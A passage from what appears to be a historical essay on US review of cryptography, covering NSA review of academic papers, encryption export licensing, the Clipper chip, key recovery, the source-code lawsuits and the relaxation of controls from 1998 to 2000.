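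Because the evidence was secret, Schwartz suggested that the group provisionally accept that private cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. In May the members voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, leaving open whether they would recommend it. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia* who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew much about cryptology and that some had worked as consultants for the NSA.

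The group considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, which would decide what counted as cryptography. It rejected the idea partly because its members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary arrangement.

*Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, published the final recommendation in July 1981 as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981). Under it, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. It would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for the opinion of a five-person committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science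 adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the advice. Publication was therefore the default, because a slow review did not hold up the journal.

Davida, the only dissenter, opposed any restraint and doubted that reviewers could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He had told Congress that microprocessors let people turn an almost abstract idea into an encryption machine overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. Others worried about the wider loss of independence. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared the agreement with the controls on physicists at Los Alamos and the 1976 rules for biologists on recombinant DNA.

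### What the review asked of authors

Authors had submitted 25 papers by 1982 without problems, according to Foley, who relies on a congressional hearing from that March. Wallerstein, writing later that year, puts the number at about 46. Both figures could be right if submissions continued at a steady pace. Forty-six was a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security. Wallerstein says the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but he does not describe the papers or the changes.

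The NSA's earlier, informal requests had sometimes been much more demanding. Deavours sent the agency a 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers had attacked the German Enigma machine before the Second World War, and asked for any deletions within about two weeks. Three months later an official telephoned and asked him not to publish it at all, because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to hold the paper back but wanted a decent reason. He also reported that a researcher at Bell Labs had withdrawn an article on an obsolete cipher machine after a visit from the NSA. The new scheme gave authors a quicker answer, some explanation and a second opinion.

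### Why authors cooperated

The threat of legal restrictions may explain some of this cooperation. The export rules were still in force, and in February 1980 the Commerce Department used its own export controls to make the organisers of a computing conference withdraw invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. A bill introduced that May would have let the Secretary of Defense forbid publication of information about items on the munitions list. Under an October draft of the study group's plan, the advisory committee would recommend whether the government should try to stop publication of a disputed paper. The group's public members may also have thought the NSA's legal position was stronger than it was, because as late as mid-September they had not received copies of the Justice Department's opinion, which had been public since February.

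But researchers had resisted when the government tried to impose conditions. The IEEE held its symposium despite Meyer's warning. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA public-key system, that it would not fund parts of his research proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money, fearing that the agency might classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected. The NSF approved his grant that December, but required him to offer potentially classifiable results for review and to delay publication for up to 60 days. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to this wording when its researcher Ronald Rivest sought a grant, and negotiated a change before he received the money in September 1981. Yet MIT was already routinely sending its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts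 for comment.

MIT's conduct suggests that academics cooperated more because voluntary review demanded little of them than because of the threat of law. The university was willing to show the NSA its work but objected to binding conditions on publication. The threat probably helped bring academics into the study group, but taking part in the scheme was a light burden once it began. The agency questioned roughly one paper in 23, and nobody had to wait for its answer. Wallerstein adds that the field was unusually easy to review because it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a government agency knew the subject well.

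The record is weaker evidence that voluntary review would have protected an important secret. Both disputes over papers ended in agreement, so they do not show what would have happened if an author had refused. The NSA itself was dissatisfied. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough could become public despite the review, because security review and journal review took place at the same time. It expected this danger to grow as more researchers entered the field.

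The scheme seems to have lost importance without formally ending. The study group had proposed a trial, lasting two years according to the National Research Council, but the council described the procedure as still in effect in 1996. It also reported that the NSA had made only a few requests for changes and that there had apparently been no long-term chilling effect on academic research. However, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law-review article, declared the voluntary system a failure and called for legislation. The scheme mattered less to the NSA once the government concentrated on products that used cryptography. Diffie and Landau argue that officials soon saw they could control the deployment of encryption even though they could not control its publication. Companies needed an export licence to sell encryption abroad, while authors were free to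 ignore the NSA's advice about their papers.

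## Encryption licensed as a weapon: the NSA's export review and the key-recovery bargain

In the early 1990s encryption was still on the munitions list, so an American company selling it abroad needed the same kind of licence as a company selling ammunition. In practice the NSA decided which products could leave the country. It wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so it cared most about how hard a product's encryption would be to break. The simplest measure of that is the length of the key.

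A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and anyone who intercepts a message can try every possible key until the text becomes readable. Each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 56-bit key therefore takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work to find as a 40-bit key. In the 1970s Diffie and Hellman imagined a special-purpose machine that could test a trillion keys a second, according to *Past, Present, and Future* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1997). It could try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about a second, but it would need 20 hours for all the 56-bit keys and about ten billion billion years for all the 128-bit keys. An intelligence agency with that machine could read 40-bit messages almost as they arrived, but it would have to choose its 56-bit targets carefully.

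Key length is an imperfect measure of a cipher's strength, because a badly designed cipher can fail however long its key is, but officials could write it into policy. The two lengths that mattered most that decade were 40 and 56 bits. Officials would usually let companies export 40-bit encryption. The 56-bit key belonged to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the government had adopted for its own unclassified data. IBM had first built a cipher with a 128-bit key and reportedly shortened it after discussions with the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

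### Licensing under the munitions list

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president put military goods on the United States Munitions List and control their export. Its Category XIII covered software that could keep information secret. Exporters had to register with the government and get a licence from the State Department. The department did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold similar products, and firms could not challenge an item's listing in court.

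The law defined exporting broadly. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, by the export lawyers Altman and McGlone, gives the example of an engineer who flies abroad with floppy disks in a coat pocket and may break the law without realising it. A company could also export technology without sending it anywhere, by giving it to a foreign employee in the United States who was not a permanent resident. This is now called a deemed export.

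The State Department had moved nine kinds of product to the Commerce Department's lighter controls, including cash machines, systems that only check passwords, and some pay-television decoders. These exceptions depended on what the encryption was for, regardless of its strength. Officials still asked about strength, because a very strong cipher in a simple device suggested that the maker had another use in mind.

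For everything else, the State Department had the legal power, but it relied "almost entirely" on the NSA's expertise to decide which products needed a licence and on what terms, Altman and McGlone report. The department did sometimes override the agency, but in the cases they describe, the NSA was willing to approve an export and the department objected to the buyer or the country, often China. An exporter therefore needed both agencies to agree, and had little chance of a licence if the NSA refused.

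The munitions list set no key length for firms to design to, so they could tell that they needed a licence but not what sort of product would get one. Products with keys of 40 bits or fewer needed approval and generally received it, and the State Department let some DES software go to financial institutions and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Altman and McGlone found that exporters mistakenly believed, among other things, that the 40-bit products needed no licence and that nobody could export DES. The NSA weighed the sensitivity of the product and the identity of its users, which let it distinguish sensibly between a bank and an unknown buyer, but a firm designing a product two years ahead could not tell how the agency would weigh them. A federal judge who later ruled against the licensing system called it "a paradigm of standardless discretion".

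The NSA understood ciphers better than any other office, but it also had a direct interest in the outcome, because an approval could make its own work harder and it lost nothing if the company lost the sale. Altman and McGlone note that the agency recognised a national interest in the success of American companies. Even so, the officials left to argue the firm's side depended on the NSA for technical advice.

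### The 40-bit understanding of 1992

Representative Mel Levine, a California Democrat, gave the NSA a reason to compromise by introducing a bill that would have allowed companies to export any commercially available encryption program. On July 17, 1992, the Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). Under the agreement, the NSA approved two RSA Data Security ciphers, RC2 and RC4, for export with keys of up to 40 bits. Industry officials could also meet the agency twice a year to ask for more liberal rules. Anyone who wanted to export a different cipher still needed the NSA's permission.

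Products that used the approved ciphers went through a fast technical review, in which the government examined them before they could be exported without an individual licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) sets out the steps. This rule gave the Commerce Department responsibility for most encryption licensing. The software had to be a mass-market product that shops or mail-order firms sold from stock and that buyers could install without much help. Users had to be unable to change the cipher or its key length.

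The firm telephoned the department for a test vector, a sample text and a key. It encrypted the text with its own software and sent the output with its application. Officials could compare this output with the correct answer to confirm that the product used the approved cipher properly. They aimed to finish in seven working days, which was possible because they had settled the difficult question of how much strength to allow before any application arrived.

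Mass-market software with other encryption went through a 15-day review. The firm sent brochures, specifications and anything else that might help, and mailed a second copy of the application to a post office box in Annapolis Junction, Maryland, near the NSA's headquarters. A firm that wanted to release source code, the version that programmers write and can alter, had to make a separate request, remove or hide the encryption in the code, and show the reviewers the sections that had contained it.

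The 1992 agreement gave companies a design they could expect the government to approve, which they had previously lacked. It also gave them a strong reason to build that design rather than a better one. The NSA kept its discretion over every other product, and the bill did not pass.

### Weaker products at home

Federal law did not restrict encryption inside the United States, so a company could sell Americans a product with a key of any length and sell foreigners a weaker version. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study based on interviews and documents, reports that many companies found this impractical and often produced only the weaker version. Reason reported that American firms made more than half their sales abroad. They needed the weaker, 40-bit version anyway, and a second version would add development and support costs and might have trouble exchanging messages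 with the first.

The export rules therefore reduced the security of products that Americans bought at home, although Congress had never limited domestic encryption by law. It is hard to say by how much, because the Congressional Research Service presents the difficulty of making two versions as the industry's argument, and companies that wanted the controls lifted had a reason to stress it. But companies did have an incentive to make only one version, and it would have been strongest for cheap mass-market software, which most people used.

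Lotus redesigned Notes, its office program for e-mail and shared documents, to satisfy the reviewers. In 1996 the company, by then part of IBM, released an international edition with 64-bit keys. The program encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the NSA could read them, and attached the result to the message. The agency then had 40 bits left to find, while anyone else had to find all 64, which takes 2^24, or nearly 17 million, times as much work. Foreign customers got much better protection against criminals and competitors than from an ordinary 40-bit product, but no better protection against the American government.

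Lotus sold a separate edition in North America without this feature, so the domestic product was not weakened. Notes matters because the NSA's review had changed the design of commercial software. The 40-bit limit only required companies to keep their exported encryption weak, but Lotus had built in an advantage for one government. The administration would soon ask the rest of the industry to do something similar.

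### The case for the controls

The government controlled encryption exports because the NSA had no other effective way to limit what its targets used. The government could not stop foreigners from writing their own encryption, but it could keep good American products from reaching them. The FBI also warned, in a classified 1992 report, that unregulated use of excellent cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. The White House (1996) defended the controls as protecting both national security and American citizens abroad, but accepted that businesses and private users had legitimate needs for encryption.

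Opponents replied that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association counted 133 American encryption products on the world market and 143 foreign ones, at least 48 of which used DES. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, had also spread around the world. The count makes it hard to claim that the controls kept strong encryption from a determined buyer, though it doesn't show how well the products worked or how many people used them.

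Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, later gave Jarvis and Martin a different account of what the agency wanted. He said its main concern was large companies. It did not much mind what hobbyists and small firms wrote, because it expected them to make mistakes it could exploit. Baker said the agency would have accepted a deal that kept every company with more than $10 million in annual revenue from writing an encryption program.

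His argument is better than the claim that the controls kept encryption out of foreign hands. Anyone could download PGP, but it was so difficult to use that most people never tried it, and many people use whatever security their software already contains. Controls on the large suppliers could therefore preserve a good deal of intelligence gathering, but only while foreign customers kept buying American software, and the controls gave those customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

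Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to assess the policy. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It found the existing policy inadequate for a society that depended on information security. According to Jarvis and Martin, the council recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States and that policy follow market forces more closely. It wanted export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated" and recommended that companies be able to export 56-bit DES products easily.

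The council's criticism is more persuasive because it supported keeping some controls. It accepted that law enforcement and intelligence had legitimate needs, but thought the government should meet them only to the extent that information could still be well protected. It believed the government was holding ordinary commercial products to a standard that no longer suited them.

The commercial damage was harder to measure. A committee that advised the president on encryption exports found a "palpable" effect in 1998. Business customers would reject a product without strong security, and some American companies had responded by encouraging foreign partners to add encryption to American programs. The committee thought that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms had benefited. If so, the controls had begun to help suppliers whose products the NSA could not review.

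### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to give users strong encryption while letting the government read their messages. Officials would supply a chip called Clipper for telephones, and later chips for computers. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each device's key and release it to investigators who had a court order. Depositing keys in advance like this is called key escrow. It is one form of key recovery, a term for any design that lets a third party, and so the government with legal authority, obtain the key to encrypted data.

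Vice President Al Gore liked the plan because, as Baker remembered him saying, every alternative required difficult and unsatisfying compromises. The administration used commercial incentives to bring in AT&T, which sold a telephone security device containing the chip. More than one agency would share custody of the keys to guard against abuse.

Users still had to trust the government not to misuse the keys, and to trust the design. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the escrow feature and keep the encryption. Jarvis and Martin doubt that his work ended the policy, since the administration was still pursuing key escrow three years later. They are probably right, though his result made the chip itself harder to defend.

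Many critics also suspected that a voluntary chip would not stay voluntary. The FBI's 1992 report had argued for prohibiting encryption that investigators could not read. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* describes documents, obtained by a privacy group, which showed that the bureau believed the government would have to mandate Clipper-type encryption within the United States. A criminal could avoid the chip by choosing another product, so a voluntary scheme would have missed many of the people it was meant to catch. The administration did not impose a domestic ban, and export licences were the main pressure it could apply without a new law.

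The Clinton administration changed the plan in July 1996. Trusted private companies would hold the keys, and officials began to speak of key recovery instead of key escrow. The new name emphasised a benefit for customers, who might lose their keys and need another way to read their files. This was a sensible selling point for stored data but a weaker one for telephone calls and other live communications, because someone who loses a key after a call can usually make another call.

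### The transfer to Commerce and the offer on 56 bits

On October 1, 1996, the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if they promised to build and market products that had it. After those two years, only products with key recovery could exceed 40 bits. The offer raised the permitted strength by a factor of 65,536, so a company that refused would be selling a far weaker product than competitors who accepted.

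The White House carried out the plan with a memorandum and Executive Order 13026 (1996), both dated November 15. They moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the control of the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to trade. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) made the corresponding change on December 30, and the Commerce Department's rule took effect the same day.

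Encryption was no longer legally a weapon, but the government still did not treat it as an ordinary commercial product. The Commerce Department usually considers whether foreign firms already sell an item before it keeps controls on it. The president's order allowed the department to consider foreign encryption but did not require it to. He declared that exports could cause harm even if comparable products were available abroad, and that officials could not discuss the facts in public or in court without revealing classified information. As in Inman's dispute with the academics, the government asked people to accept a restriction without seeing the evidence for it.

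The legal basis was also indirect. The statute behind the Commerce Department's controls had expired in 1994, and the president had kept the rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act is one of the two laws that Ball and Frazier briefly dismiss as a basis for compelled AI review. The department treated the encryption rule as a military and foreign affairs matter, so it could put the rule into effect before taking public comments.

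Exporters now faced the following requirements. Key-recovery products and 56-bit products could not go to seven countries, including Cuba and Iran, under these terms.

| Product | What the exporter had to do | Official review time |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software using 40-bit RC2 or RC4 | Pass one technical review, including the test vector | 7 working days |
| Mass-market software with other encryption | Pass one technical review, or apply for a licence if the department refused to release it | 15 working days |
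| 56-bit products without key recovery | Pass a technical review, file a key-recovery plan and report progress every six months | 15 days for the first decision |
| Key-recovery products with keys of any length | Pass a technical review and, in most cases, name an approved holder of the keys | 15 days |
| Other encryption products | Apply for a licence, decided case by case | About 40 days |

A company that wanted to export a 56-bit product had to send a letter from its senior management explaining how it would move towards key recovery, with milestones for the products and for the organisations that would hold the keys. Companies could strengthen their case by joining government pilot programmes or official committees. Reviewers looked at how much research and marketing the company planned, and how soon it would find someone to hold the keys. Distributors promised to offer key-recovery products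 made by other companies.

If officials accepted the plan, the company could export for six months. It then had to report on its progress, and officials could end the permission if it had missed its milestones. It also had to report twice a year on how much it had shipped and to whom. The plan covered products that the company had not yet made, so officials were reviewing its business strategy as well as the technology in its existing product.

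The paperwork was light. The department estimated 40 hours for a plan and eight for each progress report, so a company that filed a plan and renewed it three times over the two years would have spent 64 hours. GAO's *Bureau of Export Administration* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the department's estimate of $591,850 for the whole industry's paperwork. The government expected to spend $1 million on 13 staff in fiscal 1998. The department had not calculated the cost of designing and selling key-recovery products, which was likely to be much larger.

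Some developers felt cheated, and Dr. Dobb's Journal accused the government of a "bait-and-switch" for promising automatic licences and then demanding business plans and progress reports. The complaint is fair about the amount of supervision, but the October offer had already depended on commitments to key recovery. The rule also allowed key-recovery software to work with other encryption software, contrary to what the magazine wrote, provided that the key-recovery product gave access to whatever passed between them.

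### What a key-recovery product had to do

The product could not encrypt anything until officials with legal authority had a way to get the key without the user's knowledge or cooperation. It had to label its output with the name of the key recovery agent, the person or company that could supply the key. It also had to give officials access to messages the user received as well as those the user sent, and resist attempts to switch key recovery off.

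The key-recovery agent had to be able to supply a key within two hours of a lawful request and keep the request secret. Its employees needed clean criminal records and good credit, or a current government security clearance. If the agent's ownership changed, exports under the existing approval had to stop until the new owner met the same conditions. A company could act as its own agent, or a customer could hold its own keys, if officials approved. Officials also wanted evidence that the people holding the keys were independent of the rest of the organisation.

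A two-hour deadline may be reasonable in a kidnapping case, but it would have required a small software company to keep trusted staff available day and night for as long as its customers used the product. The keys would also have attracted thieves and foreign spies, because one break-in could expose many customers.

Reviewers were sometimes flexible about the design. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, written by export lawyers in about 1997, describes a client whose product wrapped each message in two layers of encryption. On a lawful request, the client would remove the strong outer layer and hand over what was inside, without releasing the key. The inner layer used a 40-bit key, and the government would break that layer itself. The arrangement confirms that officials thought 40-bit encryption gave little protection against them.

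### The FBI joins the review

Companies filed their plans with the Commerce Department, but other agencies took part in the review. The president's order gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption exports, which brought in the FBI, a part of the department. Altman and McGlone point out that neither had taken part in licensing decisions before. The NSA remained involved. According to FindLaw, the new arrangement in effect gave both the NSA and the FBI a veto.

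The lawyers found that the NSA's experts usually understood a product without long explanations and were the most active reviewers. They found that the FBI had little technical expertise and caused much of the delay. The NSA sometimes suggested changes to meet objections it expected from the FBI. If the regulations did not require a change, the lawyers often advised clients not to make it, and the NSA frequently approved the product anyway.

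Reviews that should have taken 15 days took up to four times as long. Companies could not safely export while they waited, because they needed a ruling to know whether their product qualified. A missed deadline therefore kept the product blocked but did not hurt the agency that caused the delay. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, promised faster work after companies complained. Matters improved, but he could not control how quickly the other agencies answered.

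These lawyers represented exporters and were irritated with the FBI, so their account is one-sided, but Reinsch's later recollections support part of it. He told Jarvis and Martin that other officials came to see why foreign customers should buy American encryption instead of Israeli, Russian or French products that the government knew nothing about, but that the FBI director "never understood". The two agencies also wanted different things from the bargain. The NSA could accept encryption it could break, but police investigators needed readable text quickly and in a form they could use in ordinary cases. A 56-bit product that a large intelligence agency might break was of little use to them, so they had more reason to insist on key recovery.

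### Why few companies delivered

The offer seemed to work at first. In October 1996 eleven companies, including IBM, Apple and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and it grew to more than 50 members. An official in Gore's office thought the administration had "a critical mass" of companies. But products were slow to follow. FindLaw's lawyers, who specialised in such approvals, knew of only one company, their own client, that had received permission for a product with keys as long as 256 bits.

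Some members of the alliance had never been enthusiastic. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, joined it but wrote in the New York Times in September 1997 that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later said that some companies had wanted to help, while others had only wanted to avoid rejecting a government proposal. A company that joined could hope for immediate permission to export 56-bit products and had to produce key recovery only later, if at all.

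The terms did little to discourage delay, because the government had given its side of the bargain first and had only a modest penalty for companies that didn't keep theirs. Each company wrote its own milestones, subject to official approval, and reviewers looked for good-faith efforts. After the two years ended, a participating company could continue supporting its 56-bit customers and apply for licences to sell them more of the same products. It could no longer win new customers with 56-bit products, which was a real loss, but it would keep much of what it had gained.

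Companies also doubted that foreign customers, such as banks, would buy software whose keys an American court could obtain. The administration needed other governments to adopt similar systems, so that customers in each country could deposit keys under their own laws. France supported the idea, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a group of 29 countries, declined to endorse key escrow in a policy paper in May 1997. The European Commission rejected it in October, warning that people who feared surveillance might stay off the internet. Without those governments' participation, an American company that kept its promise would have been at a disadvantage to foreign competitors that had made no such promise.

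In May 1997 a group of cryptographers reported that key recovery on this scale would be enormously complex, raise costs and substantially weaken security. They argued that the field did not yet have the competence to build it. The industry-funded Center for Democracy and Technology coordinated their study, and Jim Dempsey, who worked there, thought the report had stopped officials from simply asking the public to trust them. The center's funding does not make the technical argument wrong, and the requirement to supply any key within two hours illustrates the cryptographers' concern.

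Baker was less convinced by the commercial objection. He suggested that a company selling in Turkey could have left the keys there, under Turkish courts' control. He said that nobody wanted to try this, and that nobody would have relied on the NSA for a market study. He may be right that companies exaggerated. But this arrangement would have given American investigators access only through the Turkish authorities, and the NSA could hardly have asked those authorities to help it spy on their own government.

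Jarvis and Martin conclude that the industry's resistance did more than anything else to end key escrow. They interviewed eleven people in 2021, more than 20 years after the events, and none had been an FBI official. Most interviewees agreed that industry was important, though Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave more weight to court rulings and public anger over privacy. Reinsch explained well why companies did not deliver, saying that everyone understood the policy "wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work". Officials could withhold permission to export a product, but they could not make a company design a good key-recovery system or persuade foreigners to buy it.

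The two-year offer was due to end on December 31, 1998. On that day the Bureau of Export Administration issued a rule that abolished the key-recovery plans and the six-monthly progress reviews, as part of a wider relaxation of the controls. Companies could then export 56-bit products without promising anything in return, but they still had to submit them for technical review.

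## How the encryption controls were resisted, and the review that survived

Companies undermined key recovery mainly by not building it. Meanwhile, other opponents fought the export controls in court, in Congress and by showing the public how little protection the permitted keys gave. By January 2000 the government had given up most of its limits on key length, but it kept the technical review, and some encryption products still go through it.

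### Source code in court

Three lawsuits depended on whether source code is speech. Source code resembles a scientific paper because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but it also resembles a machine part because a computer can convert it into a working program. The export rules required a licence before anyone posted encryption source code online, because foreigners could download it. If the First Amendment protects source code, that requirement looks like a prior restraint.

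In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk holding source code printed in it. The department let him export the book freely but classed the disk as a munition (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). Karn sued, and Judge Charles Richey dismissed the case in March 1996. Richey could not review the disk's place on the munitions list, but he did consider the First Amendment. He found that the government controlled the disk because it would help foreigners encode their messages, regardless of the ideas the code expressed, so he could apply a fairly lenient test. Karn argued that foreigners already had these ciphers or that the NSA could break them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Richey treated this as a foreign policy dispute, "not one into which this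 Court can or will delve".

The transfer of encryption controls to the Commerce Department reopened the case. Commerce also refused Karn a licence, and the district court later ordered a hearing on whether the disk was materially more useful than the printed code for making a working encryption system. This mattered because controlling the disk achieved little if anyone willing to type out the code from the book could reproduce it.

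Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had more success in court. He wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle on paper and online. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code was speech. That December she held that requiring a license for it under the munitions rules was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in August 1997 she held the same of the Commerce Department's new rules. But her injunction protected only Bernstein, and a stay kept it from taking effect during the appeal.

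In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. Officials could refuse a licence if an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the majority considered "little better than no constraint at all". The majority then applied three safeguards that the Supreme Court had set for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A restraint may last only for a specified time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must bear the burden of going to court and proving the case. Export licensing failed because disputes between agencies had no firm deadline and applicants had no judicial review. Inman's 1979 proposal, which required a court to approve each restriction, would have come closer to meeting these requirements.

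The dissenting judge replied that most people use encryption code to protect their messages and few use it to express anything. The rules also covered hardware and let scholars print code in articles, so he thought they were aimed at what encryption does. The majority's remedy was broad because it found source code too entangled with the rest of the encryption rules to separate. If the government had ultimately lost the case, it could have lost control over far more than one student's program.

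On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion, so it never became binding precedent. In January 2000, after the Commerce Department had issued new rules, the court sent the case back to the original three judges. The department reportedly told Bernstein the next month that he could post his code. That gave him what he wanted, but other publishers could not rely on it.

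The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but would need licences for the programs. A district court ruled against him in 1998, calling source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security might still justify regulating the code if the government could show that the harms were real, and told the lower court to consider the new rules. The three cases produced a lasting appellate ruling that source code is protected speech, but no lasting ruling that bars the government from licensing its export.

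The lawsuits also offered less to software companies than to academics. Companies usually kept their source code secret, and Diffie and Landau note a widely accepted convention that information with a small enough circulation is not treated as protected speech. An aircraft's maintenance manual, for example, is treated more as part of the aircraft than as a publication. Companies therefore looked to Congress.

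### The bills in Congress

Five bills from these years show how the argument moved.

| Bill | What it would have done | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-CODE (Burns, 1996 and 1997) | Banned mandatory key recovery and relaxed export controls | Set aside in the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Secure Public Networks Act (McCain and Kerrey, 1997) | Allowed 56-bit exports on conditions, and stronger products with key recovery | Approved in committee, which never filed its report |
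| SAFE (Goodlatte, 1997) | Banned mandatory key recovery and relaxed export controls | Five committees reported conflicting versions |
| SAFE (Goodlatte, 1999) | Replaced most licences with a single technical review | Five committees reported conflicting versions |
| PROTECT (McCain, 1999) | Raised the general limit to 64 bits at once, and later to the new federal standard of at least 128 | Approved in committee |

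Pro-CODE had attracted surprising support before Senators John McCain and Bob Kerrey offered a compromise bill, according to *Encryption* (1997), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. Their bill would have written much of the administration's bargain into law. It displaced Pro-CODE and narrowly passed the committee, but went no further.

Companies had asked Congress to loosen export controls, but in the House the FBI nearly turned SAFE into a bill that imposed the first domestic controls on encryption. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told senators that he wanted key recovery built into products sold in the United States. The House Intelligence Committee then rewrote SAFE to require manufacturers to provide immediate access to readable text without the user's knowledge. The Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment after a last-minute lobbying campaign. But the chairman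 of the Rules Committee, which decided whether bills reached the House floor, opposed any bill that didn't give the police such access.

By 1999 SAFE had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House, and McCain was now promoting a bill to loosen the controls. Yet even SAFE, as Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced it, kept a 15-day technical review to confirm that a product worked as its maker claimed. Two committees lengthened this to 30 working days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the NSA opposed any law that did not require companies to tell the government what encryption they were exporting and to whom. Both sides could therefore accept some form of review, and disagreed mostly about what officials could do after it.

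### Foreign products and lost sales

The industry argued in Congress that the controls no longer kept strong encryption from foreigners. A trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993. *Encryption Technology* (Nunno, 1998) reports that Trusted Information Systems, a computer-security company, counted 653 from 29 countries in September 1997, of which 275 used DES. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries. They judged at least 167 of these to be strong, and found that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

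Different groups made these counts, so they are not a consistent series, but counting methods alone are unlikely to explain a rise of more than fivefold. Officials answered that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than advertised. The university's findings weaken only the second point.

The most prominent estimate of the damage came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, which predicted in April 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Besides lost sales of encryption products, the total included slower growth in industries that relied on encryption, savings that companies would miss online, and indirect effects throughout the economy. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the controls were expensive, but it is a poor guide to the amount, because the institute was arguing for a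 change in policy and its high figure was nearly three times its low one.

### Printed code and a machine for breaking DES

Philip Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, faced the most serious personal threat. His program had reached foreign users through the internet, although Kehl and colleagues say it had been uploaded only to American sites. The Justice Department investigated him for three years for a possible export violation, then dropped the case without charging him or explaining why.

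MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book contributed to the decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. A prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why he belonged in prison for electronically releasing a program that anyone could buy in print and mail abroad.

Network Associates later used the same gap commercially. It bought Zimmermann's firm in 1997 but could not export PGP, because the software had 128-bit keys and no key recovery. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had developed its own version from the specifications in a book by Zimmermann. A Dutch firm sold this version under the PGP name. Network Associates believed this was legal because the Swiss developers had received the book but no technical help. Their version is better evidence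 than any survey that the controls were failing, because it put an American brand of strong encryption on sale in Europe without an American export.

Other opponents showed that keys of the permitted lengths could be broken. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student linked 250 computers and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The same computers would have needed about 26 years for an equivalent search for a 56-bit key, but a volunteer group using thousands of machines broke one that year in five months. Both were answering challenges set by RSA Data Security, which wanted the limits lifted.

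In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke 56-bit DES in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000. The following January the machine and a network of nearly 100,000 PCs together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. (The Congressional Research Service conflates the two attempts.) Diffie and Hellman had imagined such a machine in the 1970s, but a small non-profit had built one. Any foreign intelligence service, and many companies, could afford to do the same, which made it difficult to present 56 bits as a fair compromise between security and surveillance.

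### The retreat of 1998 to 2000

The government relaxed the controls in steps. In July 1998 it announced that banks in 45 countries could receive strong encryption without key recovery. In September it promised to free 56-bit products from the controls, two months after the foundation's machine showed how weak they were. The December rules also allowed keys of any length for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and, in many countries, for insurers, health-care companies and online merchants.

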